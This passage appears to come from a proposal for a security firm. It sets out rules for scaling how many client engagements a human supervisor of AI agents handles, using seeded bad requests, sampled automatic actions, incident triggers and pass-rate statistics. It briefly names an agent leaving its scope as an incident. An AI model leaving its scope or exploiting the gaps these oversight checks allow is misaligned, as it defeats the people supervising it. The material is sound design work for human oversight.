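| What the firm checks | Add one engagement if | Remove one if |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded bad requests | The supervisor misses no more than 2 of 61 | The supervisor misses 3 or more in a block of 29 |
| Late answers | They stay within the contract's limit throughout, and no urgent request is late | They exceed the limit two weeks running, or an urgent request is late |
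| Random sample of automatic actions | None of 59 should have waited for approval | One should have waited and could have caused serious harm |
| Incidents | There have been none | The supervisor approves a harmful action, or an agent leaves the scope |
| Model, harness and type of client | None has changed during the period | One has changed enough to affect the number or difficulty of requests |

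The firm has to repeat all these checks after each increase, because good results with two engagements don't show that the supervisor can handle three. It should also count how many good requests the supervisor refuses.

The test with seeded requests is deliberately strict. A supervisor who misses 10% of bad requests has about a 5% chance of passing, and one who misses 5% has about a 41% chance. The rule for removing an engagement is more lenient about chance misses. In any block of 29 seeded requests, it would catch about 95% of supervisors who miss 20% of bad requests and wrongly reduce the workload of about 18% of those who miss 5%.

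With one seeded request per shift, collecting 61 results would take about 12 weeks, so going from one engagement to four would take at least 37 weeks. More frequent seeds would speed this up but make the results less realistic. Realism is already a problem with one engagement, because a supervisor would see only about 18 real requests per shift.

APTS has comparable rules for agent autonomy. From Tier 2, OWASP requires platforms to govern changes of autonomy level (AL-025) and to adjust the level after investigating an incident (AL-026). Under this proposal, the firm would instead reduce the supervisor's workload before investigating, because the other clients remain exposed while it looks for the cause. If a supervisor with only one engagement fails the test, a second person should review every risky request until the supervisor passes.

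To be able to reduce a supervisor's workload in the middle of a test, the firm should either name a colleague in advance who has spare capacity and already knows the client's scope, or agree with the client beforehand that it may pause the test. Without either arrangement, the firm would be under pressure to ignore its own workload rule when a supervisor was struggling most.
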